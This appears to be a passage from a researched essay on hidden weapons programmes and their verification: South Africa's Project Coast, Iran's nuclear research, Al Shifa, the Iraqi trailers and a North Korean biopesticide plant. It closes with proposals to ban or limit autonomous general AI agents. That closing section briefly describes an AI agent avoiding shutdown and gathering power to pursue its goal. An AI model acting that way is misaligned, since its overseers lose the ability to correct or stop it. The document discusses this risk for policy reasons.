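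President F.W. de Klerk, who had taken office in 1989, was also losing patience with the military. In 1992 he told General Pierre Steyn to investigate claims that the security forces were behind some of the country's political violence. Someone broke into Steyn's house and stole his computer. The chief of the Defence Force, A.J. Liebenberg, told Steyn, "You are messing with the system," when he complained of being watched.

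*De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme* (James, 2026) reports that de Klerk was shocked to learn about the biological weapons program and moved to suspend those involved. But he had known at least something about the project for some time. Gould and Folb record that he had ordered it not to produce lethal chemical agents, in March 1990 according to their article and March 1991 according to their book.

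In 1994 the American and British governments pressed South Africa over what they considered an incomplete annual declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention. They were also worried about Basson, who had left the army and was making trips to Libya. Nelson Mandela's new government took him back as an army surgeon in 1995, possibly to keep an eye on him. Project Coast officially closed the same year, although *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould, 2005) dates its real end to 1993.

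The public still knew little about Project Coast until January 1997, when narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of selling MDMA. Investigators then found trunks of the project's documents at the home of one of his associates. The National Intelligence Agency seized the documents, which prosecutors and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission were able to use.

The commission held its public hearing from 8 June to 31 July 1998. Gould and Folb describe it as the first time anywhere that a military establishment had to account openly for such a program. Knobel testified that the project had never considered building an offensive biological capability, but the project's own papers listed offensive biological research among its aims.

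### The trial and what followed

Basson's trial opened in Pretoria in October 1999. He faced 67 charges, including murder, drug dealing and fraud. Prosecutors called 153 witnesses, and Basson was the only witness for the defence. On 11 April 2002 Judge Willie Hartzenberg acquitted him of all remaining charges.

The judge had earlier dismissed several murder charges because the alleged crimes took place outside South Africa. He also rejected important testimony. Goosen, for example, linked Basson to a plot to murder a conscript, but the dates he gave did not fit. Goosen had lost his job at Roodeplaat in 1986 and believed someone had set him up, which gave him a possible motive to blame Basson.

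To prove fraud, prosecutors had to show that Basson had used hidden companies for himself rather than for the state. Project Coast had been designed to make state money look private, so an offshore company could have been either a military front or Basson's own. The judge accepted that the WPW companies had served the Defence Force, while the forensic auditor believed that Basson had benefited from them. The acquittal settled Basson's criminal liability but did not cast doubt on the military's founding of Delta G and Roodeplaat as fronts.

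In 2005 the Constitutional Court ruled that South African courts could try Basson for alleged crimes committed abroad, but prosecutors did not bring a new case. *How Mbeki’s NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable* (James, 2026) attributes this to legal mistakes, political caution and problems with the evidence.

Basson went on working as a cardiologist, and the Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA) charged him with unprofessional conduct in 2007. He argued that he had acted as a soldier, not as a doctor, according to MedicalBrief's *SAMA calls for expulsion of Wouter Basson from register*. A disciplinary committee found him guilty in December 2013, according to the HPCSA's *An update on the case of Dr Wouter Basson*. In 2019 the High Court ruled that two of the committee's three members should have stepped down because of bias. The court called the council's efforts a "comedy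 of errors", MedicalBrief reported, and two higher courts refused to hear the council's appeal.

The council tried again with a new committee, which was due to hear the case in September 2024 but postponed it. On 9 April 2025, two days before he was due to respond to the charges, Basson asked the High Court to stop the proceedings permanently, arguing that the council had delayed for 20 years. No ruling appears to have been published.

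He was still speaking publicly about Project Coast in 2026. That September, the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *SALC condemns platforming of “Dr Death” and Project Coast abuses* (2026) criticised the organisers of a ticketed event where he was to present the program, saying that the event appeared to celebrate his role and ignore the victims.

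## Iran: weapons-related research under university and research-centre names

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has concluded that Iran carried out coordinated research relevant to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003. Iran denies having had such a program. Much of the research took place in military institutes with academic names, and some of the people and equipment were in universities. The agency found no sign that the work went beyond studies, experiments and the acquisition of skills, so inspectors had no weapons factory like Al Hakam to look for.

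Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids it from making nuclear weapons. Under a 1974 agreement, it must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors regularly visit the sites that hold it. In 2011 Iran had declared 15 nuclear facilities and nine smaller locations, all nine of them in hospitals. But many physicists work in ordinary universities, and a physics department that held no nuclear material did not have to be declared.

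### The Physics Research Centre and the AMAD Plan

Iran set up the Physics Research Centre in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the centre prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents and gave scientific advice to the Ministry of Defence. Like the Soviet "closed legend", this gave a defensive reason for secret military work. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), based largely on information from other governments, says instead that the centre managed an undeclared nuclear program under the supervision of a defence research institute.

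The profile *Physics Research Center (PHRC)* on Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, lists the centre's address as a post-office box at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. A supplier who checked the address would have found a real university. In February 1998 the British government named the centre as a buyer for weapons programs, but added that it also did unrelated business.

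Iran said the centre stopped this work in 1998 and became a Biological Studies Centre. By 2002 the site also housed an Institute of Applied Physics. According to Iran, the main aim by then was to use universities, especially Malek Ashtar University near Isfahan, for the ministry's teaching and research needs. Defence ministries in many countries pay universities for research, so this link proves little by itself.

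Other governments told the agency that Iran had by then brought the centre's nuclear work together under the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The plan covered uranium processing, explosives and the redesign of a missile warhead. Most of its activity seems to have taken place in 2002 and 2003.

In late 2003 senior officials ordered a halt, reportedly because they worried about security in and around Iraq. Staff stayed on to write up their results, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces. A research program can survive a shutdown like this fairly well, because its main products are reports and trained people.

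According to the same report, some of the work later resumed under a ministry body called SADAT. Its seven or more centres openly did conventional military research, some of it with possible nuclear uses, and used university laboratories and students. Many of the students, who were working towards real degrees, may not have known who else wanted their results. In 2008 Fakhrizadeh became head of Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran and merged the centres into it. In 2011 he moved to a neighbouring site to lead a new defence research organisation.

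### Purchases in a university's name

In 2006 the agency reported traces of highly enriched uranium on vacuum equipment at a university in Tehran. Inspectors believed the equipment had come from a physics laboratory at Lavisan-Shian, according to the Mail & Guardian. Such equipment can be used with the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but it has many other uses. Iran said that nobody had bought or used the equipment for nuclear work.

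Iran later said that the Physics Research Centre's former head, who also taught at the university, had bought the equipment for the university's physics department to coat mirrors and other optical parts. He had also bought magnets, supposedly for physics experiments, and a balancing machine for the mechanical engineers. In February 2008 the agency found these answers "not inconsistent" with the stated uses and closed the question. This was a weak clearance, because physics departments do use vacuum pumps and magnets, and the explanation could be true even if the centre had also wanted the equipment for itself.

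Other purchases went through companies that looked private. According to the 2011 report, one of them, Kimia Maadan, was a front company for the AMAD Plan's chemical engineering work and also helped Iran's civilian atomic energy organisation buy supplies. People linked to the plan had tried to obtain dual-use goods such as high-speed cameras and radiation detectors. Iran acknowledged an enquiry about one camera, but said it had never bought the camera and that the enquiry was for conventional purposes.

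The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) was more cautious about the companies. It said their hidden purchases had mainly supported nuclear fuel production, and it noted Iran's complaint that sanctions made ordinary buying difficult. A disguised buyer may therefore be evading sanctions rather than hiding weapons work, though South Africa's front companies did both.

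### Documents and the charge of forgery

Most of what the agency knew about the AMAD Plan came from over a thousand pages of electronic files that one government had supplied, including letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings. The agency learned of the files in 2005. In May 2008, Iran responded with a 117-page assessment in which it called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated", and argued that anyone could have altered electronic files. But Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations in them, and agreed that the activities described would amount to a nuclear weapons program if the information were true.

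The agency thought forgery unlikely because the files were extensive and technically consistent. More than ten governments had also provided travel, financial and purchasing records that tended to support them. These governments may have shared intelligence with one another, so they should not be counted as ten independent sources. In October 2015 inspectors visited two workshops named in the files and found that they matched the descriptions. This made the files more believable, but a forger with good intelligence could also have described real workshops.

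In April 2018 Israel announced that it had taken a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse. The next day, the IAEA (2018) repeated its 2015 conclusions in a statement. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that the agency now has the whole archive.

### Interviews

The IAEA also questioned people who had worked with Iran. One of them, a member of the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology, said in 2007 that Iran had also received weapon design information. By 2015 the IAEA had found no Iranian activity that it could trace directly to such information.

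A foreign scientist who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program worked in Iran from about 1996 until 2001 or 2002. He also lectured there on the physics of explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed his stay through three routes, including a meeting with him. Iran acknowledged his presence but said he was there to help produce nanodiamonds, an industrial material. The same expertise is useful for nanodiamonds and for weapons, so his work may have served both purposes.

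### Demolished buildings

Iran cleared the whole Lavisan-Shian site in late 2003 and early 2004. According to Albright and colleagues, whose institute published satellite images of the razed site, the IAEA used those images to request access, and inspectors arrived in June 2004. The Mail & Guardian instead wrote that the IAEA had asked to investigate before Iran cleared the site. The inspectors could take no useful samples, and Iran did not let them examine the rubble it had removed. Iran said it cleared the site because the city needed the land for a road.

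Inspectors visited Parchin, a military complex, twice in 2005 and found nothing relevant. They later learned of a building they had not visited, where Iran had reportedly installed a chamber for explosive tests, and in February 2012 they asked to see it. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing its walls, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground.

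When the agency obtained samples from the building in September 2015, the chamber was not there. Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no trace of them, which undermined that explanation. The samples did not prove the accusation either. They contained two particles of apparently processed uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

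### Uranium particles found years later

Handling uranium as a powder, gas or metal dust spreads tiny particles that settle in cracks, ducts and soil. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and laboratories look for single particles and measure their isotopes, the different forms of uranium atom. The mix of isotopes shows whether the uranium was enriched, and a particle's chemistry and shape can also show whether it was processed. Uranium decays so slowly that a particle may remain identifiable decades later, and it is hard to remove every particle from a building.

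In 2019 and 2020 inspectors visited three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites and found man-made uranium particles at each, the IAEA (2025) reported:

| Site | What the agency thinks it was | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Varamin | A pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999 to 2003 | A sodium sulphate plant that closed in 2004 because it was uneconomic |
| Marivan | A site for explosive tests | Buildings that had served a mine, and a depot for defusing old munitions |
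| Turquzabad | A store for contaminated equipment from the earlier program, 2009 to 2018 | A yard for scrap, detergents and other goods |

Iran blamed sabotage for the uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad. In its reply, published by the IAEA as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran says its security services had recently found further signs of sabotage. It also objects to the agency's finding that particles at Turquzabad matched some from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared nuclear site in Tehran, and says it never received the data. If the match is right, a saboteur would have needed uranium like the laboratory's, which makes Iran's explanation much less likely, but outsiders cannot check the measurements.

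The same laboratory shows why material accounting is of limited use for research. In 2011 the agency measured 19.8 kg less uranium material there than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared, a difference of about 7 per cent. In 2014 it reassessed the figures and judged the possible shortfall to be within the normal uncertainties of measurement and accounting. In June 2025 a resolution by the agency's board again described some of the material as unaccounted for (IAEA, 2025). Iran insists that none is missing. Experiments can use so little uranium that, unlike Iraq's missing growth medium, its loss is hard to distinguish from a measuring error.

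### Research that leaves no particles

A computer simulation of a nuclear explosion uses no uranium, so swipe samples from the desks would not reveal it. Some laboratory work can also avoid leaving uranium traces if staff use a substitute material, as the AMAD Plan's staff reportedly did in some experiments. In such cases, inspectors have to rely on files, publications and people. AI experiments that need little computing power present a similar difficulty.

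The agency searched published papers and found that researchers at Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir universities had studied how neutrons move through materials, a normal subject in reactor physics. But one government had reported that in 2005 a senior SADAT official had asked Shahid Beheshti University for help with calculations relevant to a nuclear explosive.

Iran said the papers the agency had identified came from the work of one person who had written a doctoral thesis, and it showed inspectors the thesis in April 2015. The agency noticed similarities between the papers and secret studies that other governments had described, including matching text and some of the same parameters. The same person could have written both, or a forger could have copied from the published papers. Iran denied that anyone had modelled a nuclear explosive. It also refused to discuss related work on ordinary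 explosives, saying that work was for conventional weapons.

The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. The agency had no physical evidence to test this conclusion against, although it later had such evidence at Varamin.

### How the agency's conclusions changed

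| Report | Finding | Degree of confidence | Iran's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Weapons-relevant work under a structured program before the end of 2003, some of it possibly continuing | The information is "overall, credible" and "indicates" this | The main documents are forgeries |
| December 2015 | A coordinated effort before the end of 2003, then some uncoordinated activities | The agency "assesses" this, and has "no credible indications" of such work after 2009 | No coordinated weapons program existed |
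| May 2025 | An "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s, with some use of undeclared nuclear material | The agency "concludes" this, but has no credible indications of such a program now | Israel fabricated the evidence, and the agency's board closed the matter in 2015 |

The 2015 report found no sign of undeclared fuel production beyond what Iran had already admitted. The particles were the main new physical evidence behind the firmer language of 2025. Iran is right that the board ended its consideration of the matter in December 2015, but inspectors collected these samples four or five years later.

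Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, announced the 2025 conclusion in June. His *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* seemed to count Turquzabad among the program's three sites. Albright and colleagues instead list Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, and treat Turquzabad as a later storage site, which fits the board's resolution better. They also argue that the agency understates what happened after 2003. They believe weapons work continued on a smaller and better-hidden scale, which the agency has never concluded.

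### After the strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear sites.

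By November 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. Their only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has not said what happened to the more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium it had before the strikes. The IAEA is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

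The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say no technical obstacle prevents inspections. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA has asked for "incremental steps" towards renewed access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

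The agency can still study the samples and documents it collected before the strikes, so its findings about the years before 2003 do not depend on inspectors returning. Satellite images can show lorries, digging and repairs at the bombed sites, but not what a container holds. Inspectors would need access to count the enriched uranium or to look for the equipment that left Turquzabad in 2018, which the agency still has not located.

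## Civilian plants wrongly suspected of hiding weapons work

In August 1998 the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan that it believed was helping to make nerve gas, but nobody has confirmed that it was. In May 2003 the United States announced that two trailers found in Iraq were mobile biological weapons plants. Iraq almost certainly built them to make hydrogen for weather balloons. An accusation against a North Korean pesticide plant remains unresolved because no outside inspector is known to have examined the plant.

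### The Al Shifa factory

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. On 20 August American cruise missiles hit the group's camps in Afghanistan and destroyed the Al Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, where a guard died.

The main evidence was soil that a CIA operative had collected near the factory. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used in making the nerve agent VX. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were on the National Security Council staff at the time of the strike, defended it in The New York Review of Books in 2001. They wrote that the CIA could think of no explanation for the amount of EMPTA in the sample except VX production.

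Some officials had doubts before the strike. Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programs at the National Security Council, warned that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility", according to the 9/11 Commission. She also called the factory's link to Osama bin Laden "rather uncertain". Her superior, Samuel Berger, told the commission that he had imagined sparing the factory and then seeing nerve gas released in the New York subway two weeks later. Fear of such an attack may be a reasonable ground for acting on weaker evidence, though it does not show that the factory was involved in making nerve gas.

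The factory made medicines. Michael Barletta, a researcher whom Benjamin and Simon quote, gathered press reports that it employed more than 300 people and supplied 50 to 60 per cent of Sudan's pharmaceutical needs. The CIA knew that Al Shifa produced drugs, but Berger and the cabinet did not, and had been calling it simply a chemical plant. A factory that makes medicines can also be used for weapons work, as Iraq showed by making botulinum toxin at a real vaccine plant. But the officials who chose the target did not know that Al Shifa had an ordinary reason to buy and store chemicals.

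The claimed link to bin Laden was indirect. American officials said he had given money to Sudan's Military Industrial Corporation, a state body that they believed included Al Shifa. The plant's registered owner was a businessman, Salah Idris. The US Treasury froze his assets after the strike, then released them several months later when he sued. Officials said they did so to avoid revealing secret intelligence in court. That may be true, but outsiders still have no evidence of the link to examine.

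Ed Whitfield, a Republican congressman, cited New York Times reporting to argue that officials had since conceded they could not substantiate the claim that bin Laden financed the factory. Whitfield (1998), in *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings*, also said that in January 1996 the CIA had withdrawn more than 100 reports from one source on terrorist threats in Sudan because they were fabricated. American spies had left the country around the same time, so the agency had few reliable ways to check what it heard about the plant.

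### Testing the soil again

Idris commissioned his own study of samples from the ruins, led by Thomas Tullius, a chemistry professor at Boston University. European laboratories tested the samples for EMPTA and its breakdown product, EMPA, and found neither.

The absence of EMPTA means little. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that when one of the laboratories added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, it could recover less than 2 per cent after five days. The absence of EMPA is more informative because EMPA probably lasts for years. British scientists found a very similar breakdown product of the nerve agent sarin in a Kurdish village four years after Iraq attacked it.

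The CIA's soil sample was reportedly analyzed a month after it was collected. If EMPTA disappears as quickly as it did in the same experiment, either the soil originally held a great deal of it or something about how the sample was stored slowed the breakdown. The US government did not release enough detail to show which.

Benjamin replied to critics in a 2002 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. He pointed out that Idris had paid for the study while suing the United States, that Tullius had never gone to Sudan, and that firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had washed the site before anyone took samples. Tullius had also not published his results. These are fair objections, and the water could have carried away some of the EMPA.

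The United States could have settled part of the dispute by letting an independent laboratory analyse its soil sample. Human Rights Watch reported that Washington refused and also rejected Sudan's call for a Security Council investigation. In a letter urging an inspection, Human Rights Watch (1998) recalled a Sudanese minister's 1997 statement that anyone, including a UN mission, could come and look for chemical weapons. The minister added that the visitors would have to declare at the end that there was nothing there. No inspector could promise that in advance, but the United States could have asked Sudan to drop the condition.

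Kroll Associates, an American investigation firm, found no sign of secret activity at the factory and no more security than a chemical plant would normally have, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which opposed the strike. Ordinary security is only modest evidence of innocence, because heavy guarding would have drawn attention to a hidden program.

The agency that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention contradicted the American claim that EMPTA has no lawful use, the World Socialist Web Site (1998) reported, citing the New York Times. Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, accepted that other explanations for the chemical were conceivable but thought none plausible at Al Shifa. He noted that samples from other suspicious places in Sudan had not contained it, but also wrote that the intelligence did not show what part, if any, the plant had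 played in making, storing or moving VX.

Bill Clinton, Al Gore, the national security adviser Sandy Berger, the CIA's director George Tenet and the counterterrorism chief Richard Clarke all told the 9/11 Commission that the decision to bomb the al-Shifa plant in Sudan had been right, citing a soil sample. The commission wrote in its 2004 report that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

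Benjamin and Simon cite Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member who testified in 2001 that people had told him of chemical weapons work in Hilat Koko, another part of Khartoum. They accept that the missiles may therefore have hit the wrong target, though they think it more likely that both sites were involved. Al-Fadl's testimony gives some reason to suspect Sudan and al-Qaeda, but it is not evidence against Al Shifa.

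### The Iraqi trailers

The story of Iraq's mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. He said that in 1995 Iraq had planned seven mobile plants, six on lorry trailers and one on railway wagons, to make biological agents out of sight of UN inspectors. He claimed to have managed one of them. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, relied on Curveball's account in his address to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

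German intelligence would not let the CIA question Curveball directly. Pentagon officers translated the German reports back into English, which led to misunderstandings, according to a Senate report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability*. Some CIA officers argued in December 2002 that nobody should rely on him. Analysts who trusted him replied that his account was detailed and technically accurate, and that American contractors had found his design worked. But a trained chemical engineer could have invented a workable design even if no such plant existed.

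In April and May 2003, coalition forces took possession of two trailers in northern Iraq carrying tanks, pumps, a cooling unit and a steel vessel. Nine technical experts examined them on 25 and 26 May. Their preliminary findings, dated 27 May, appear in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technical Engineering Exploitation of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003). The experts concluded that the trailers, as configured, could not produce biological agents, and that the equipment seemed designed to make a gas by chemical reaction. They could not rule out hydrogen, although some features seemed unsuited to making it.

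The next day the US government released the CIA's *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003). The paper called the discovery the strongest evidence yet that Iraq was hiding a biological weapons program, and expressed confidence that the more complete trailer was a production plant.

They explained away almost everything that did not fit:

| What the investigators found | The CIA's explanation in May 2003 |
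|---|---|
| The trailers differed from Curveball's description | Iraq had improved the design |
| Samples showed no biological agents or growth medium | Iraq had probably decontaminated the equipment |
| Iraqi officials said the trailers made hydrogen for artillery weather balloons | Hydrogen was a plausible cover story |
| The equipment captured and compressed its exhaust gas | Iraq wanted to conceal what it was producing |

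Each explanation was possible, and Iraq had cleaned Al Hakam before inspectors arrived in 1991. But the analysts had expected negative samples, so negative results could not change their minds. Their one chemical argument against hydrogen was that preliminary tests had found urea and sodium azide, which they said did not support the Iraqi story.

The engineers had a simpler explanation for the gas equipment, that the trailers were for making gas. Their full report, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003), followed in June. They calculated that capturing the exhaust from one 24-hour run of bacteria would fill about 160 gas cylinders. The trailer held five, so the crew would have had to change them every 45 minutes and bring another lorry to carry them. The engineers also found a compressor in what looked like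 an explosion-proof box, which suits a flammable gas but serves no purpose in growing bacteria. They now thought the trailers could produce hydrogen, though at a serious risk of explosion.

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group judged that the trailers were impractical for making biological agents and "almost certainly designed and built for the generation of hydrogen". It found aluminium hydroxide, a by-product of one way of making hydrogen, at the bottom of the vessel. It also obtained the original contract and test papers from Al Kindi, the state company in Mosul that built the trailers.

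Al Kindi's declaration to the United Nations in December 2002 had listed a "production station" for hydrogen gas, but the CIA believed Iraq had not declared the equipment and found this suspicious. Poor engineering, rather than a secret purpose, explained why the trailer was inefficient and larger than a normal hydrogen unit, two features the CIA had also questioned. Iraq's Republican Guard artillery, for whom Al Kindi had built the trailers, had similarly complained that the plant was too bulky and the trailer not rugged enough.

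A Defense Intelligence Agency spokesman said in 2006 that the engineers' findings had contributed to the survey group's work, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Anyone who had read only the CIA's May 2003 paper would not have known about those findings. John McLaughlin, a former CIA deputy director, later said he had not known before Powell's speech that Curveball was a likely fabricator, and that he would never have allowed the material to be used if he had known.

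### The Pyongyang Bio-technical Institute

In June 2015 North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un touring the Pyongyang Bio-technical Institute. They said the institute made a biopesticide from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the bacterium Iraq had used for its cover story at Al Hakam. The following month Melissa Hanham, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued on the website 38 North that the institute could produce anthrax in militarily useful quantities.

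Hanham had studied the published pictures, which showed fermenters and drying equipment that could process anthrax as well as a pesticide. Some of the machinery looked like the kind that export controls were meant to keep out of North Korea. An army unit ran the institute. Iraq and the Soviet Union had both used civilian microbiology as cover. She also noted that Kim's visit came just after the US military admitted sending live anthrax to a base in South Korea by mistake, and might have been a reply.

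Each point is open to reasonable objections. A biopesticide plant needs fermenters and dryers, so their presence does not distinguish it from a weapons plant. North Korea's army runs farms and factories, and the country struggles to feed itself and to import chemicals, so it has a use for domestically made pesticide. A buyer under sanctions may also obtain equipment illicitly even for civilian use. It would be strange for the government to publish photographs of a secret weapons plant unless it wanted foreigners to worry. The photographs showed no obvious high-containment laboratory, but this is weak evidence of innocence, since Al Hakam also lacked one, which misled inspectors.

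North Korea's National Defence Commission denied the charge in July. In an insulting statement, it invited all 535 members of the US Congress to see the institute for themselves. The invitation was closer to a taunt than an offer of inspection, and it didn't mention samples, records or staff interviews.

Hanham made a good case that the institute could produce a weapon, but photographs cannot show that it has done so or that anyone plans to. An inspector would want to see sales records, test the pesticide on insects, and compare the amount of growth medium the institute had bought with the amount of pesticide it had made.

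### The base-rate problem

If very few plants are hiding weapons work, most of the plants flagged by a fairly accurate test can still be innocent. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

Suppose a country has 500 plants with suitable equipment, and 2 of them hide banned work. A test flags 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the 2 guilty plants and 24.9 of the 498 innocent ones, or 26.7 in all. A flagged plant therefore has only about a 7 per cent chance of being guilty.

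Inspectors can then apply a second test, equally accurate, to the flagged plants. What they learn depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes:

| Stage | Guilty plants | Innocent plants | Chance that a plant in this group is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 2 | 498 | 0.4 per cent |
| Flagged by one test | 1.8 | 24.9 | 7 per cent |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 1.6 | 1.2 | 57 per cent |
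| Flagged by two tests, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 1.6 | 12.5 | 12 per cent |

The first test flags 90 per cent of guilty plants and 5 per cent of innocent ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 18. A second independent flag multiplies them by 18 again. More than two in five of the plants flagged twice would still be innocent, so two flags are a good reason to inspect a plant but a poor reason to bomb it. Requiring two flags also reduces the share of violators caught from 90 to 81 per cent.

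The result depends as much on the starting figure as on the test. If inspectors had good grounds for thinking that one plant in ten was a weapons site, a single flag would raise the chance that the flagged plant was one to 67 per cent. Al Hakam gave analysts a reason to look harder at biopesticide plants run by armies, but they cannot work out from one case what share of such plants are weapons sites. In practice, analysts rarely know any of these numbers, but the calculation is still useful because it makes them ask how many innocent plants would have looked just as suspicious.

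### What misled analysts and what corrected them

Analysts sometimes counted one piece of evidence twice. Shortly before the embassy bombings, Clarke's staff wrote that bin Laden almost certainly had access to VX made in Sudan. Senior State Department officials believed they had independently received a similar assessment. The 9/11 Commission concluded that both groups had probably relied on the same report.

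Curveball recognised one of the trailers in photographs as a plant like his own, and the CIA cited this in support of his story. But he could not independently confirm his own account. Three other sources had also mentioned mobile facilities, though one said they made single-cell protein and another's information suggested research rather than production.

Other evidence was accurate but could easily have been true of an innocent site. Al Shifa handled chemicals, the trailers had a steel vessel and a compressor, and an army unit ran the Pyongyang institute. These features justified further questions, but listing more of them added little to the case.

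The best corrections came from checking specific, falsifiable claims. Curveball had said that Iraq hid its mobile plants at real seed-processing sites. At Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, he had described vehicle entrances at the ends of a building. Investigators from the Iraq Survey Group found continuous sheet metal where he had placed the entrances, no sign that anyone had removed a door, and walls outside that would have blocked a lorry. At Al Ahrar, another seed plant, the doorways were too low for the trailers he had described. Both sites contained genuine seed-processing equipment, so intelligence agencies had suspected working agricultural plants because of his claims.

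He claimed he was present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began.

These checks had limits. The Iraq Survey Group spoke to more than 60 people and found some of them evasive, and looters had wrecked several sites before investigators could examine them. In its main findings, the group wrote that it had found no evidence of mobile plants but could not rule them out. Iraqi officials had discussed a transportable system in 1987 before choosing to build Al Hakam instead.

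Most of the corrections in Iraq depended on access that nobody had before the invasion. The engineers could then trace the trailer's wiring by hand, and investigators could measure doorways and question Curveball's former colleagues. At Al Shifa, missiles destroyed the plant before any outside inspector could look for similar evidence.

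## What a tools-only rule for AI would allow a coding assistant to do

A tools-only rule would permit AI tools and narrow systems but ban autonomous general agents. Such a rule exists only in proposals, and no government bans these agents. An inspector at an AI company would therefore have no rule comparable to the ban on growing anthrax for weapons, which an inspector can apply at a pesticide plant suspected of doing so. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some kinds of AI, but Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that the Act does not stop companies from developing systems that outperform people at almost everything.

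### Tools and agents

An AI tool gives a person information or a draft, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent takes actions on its own. If a program keeps crashing, a tool might explain the fault and suggest a correction, while an agent would edit the files, run the program, read the error message and try again until it worked.

The same AI model can serve as a tool or an agent. A language model only produces text, and it becomes an agent when other software, often called a harness, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. There are many degrees between tool and agent, depending on how often a person steps in.

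Agents can also be narrow. A self-driving car makes its own decisions for hours, but it cannot draft a contract or design a circuit. The proposals are mainly about agents that can do almost any task a skilled person can do at a computer.

### Two proposals for drawing the line

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He wants governments to judge AI systems by three properties:

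- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can carry out long or complex real-world tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality** is strong if the system does many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems that lack at least one of the three properties, though with effort. A system with all three could replace whole companies and design better versions of itself until nobody could control it.

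Aguirre's plan is less absolute than a tools-only rule. A developer could train a system that was strong in all three properties if a national authority approved its safety plan first. Aguirre would ban outright only models that exceed a limit on computing power, which governments could agree to raise. The limit is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training, or 10²⁰ per second for running the model.

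Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, would rather build AI systems without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody yet knows how to give an agent goals that reliably prevent unwanted behaviour. Even a harmless goal can give an agent reasons to avoid being switched off or to gather power, since both help it achieve that goal.

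The proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could estimate whether a drug will work and help design the experiment, but people would decide whether to run it. Its training would not reward it for changing anything in the outside world. Users could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody heard its answers, so that it could not make a forecast come true by publishing it.

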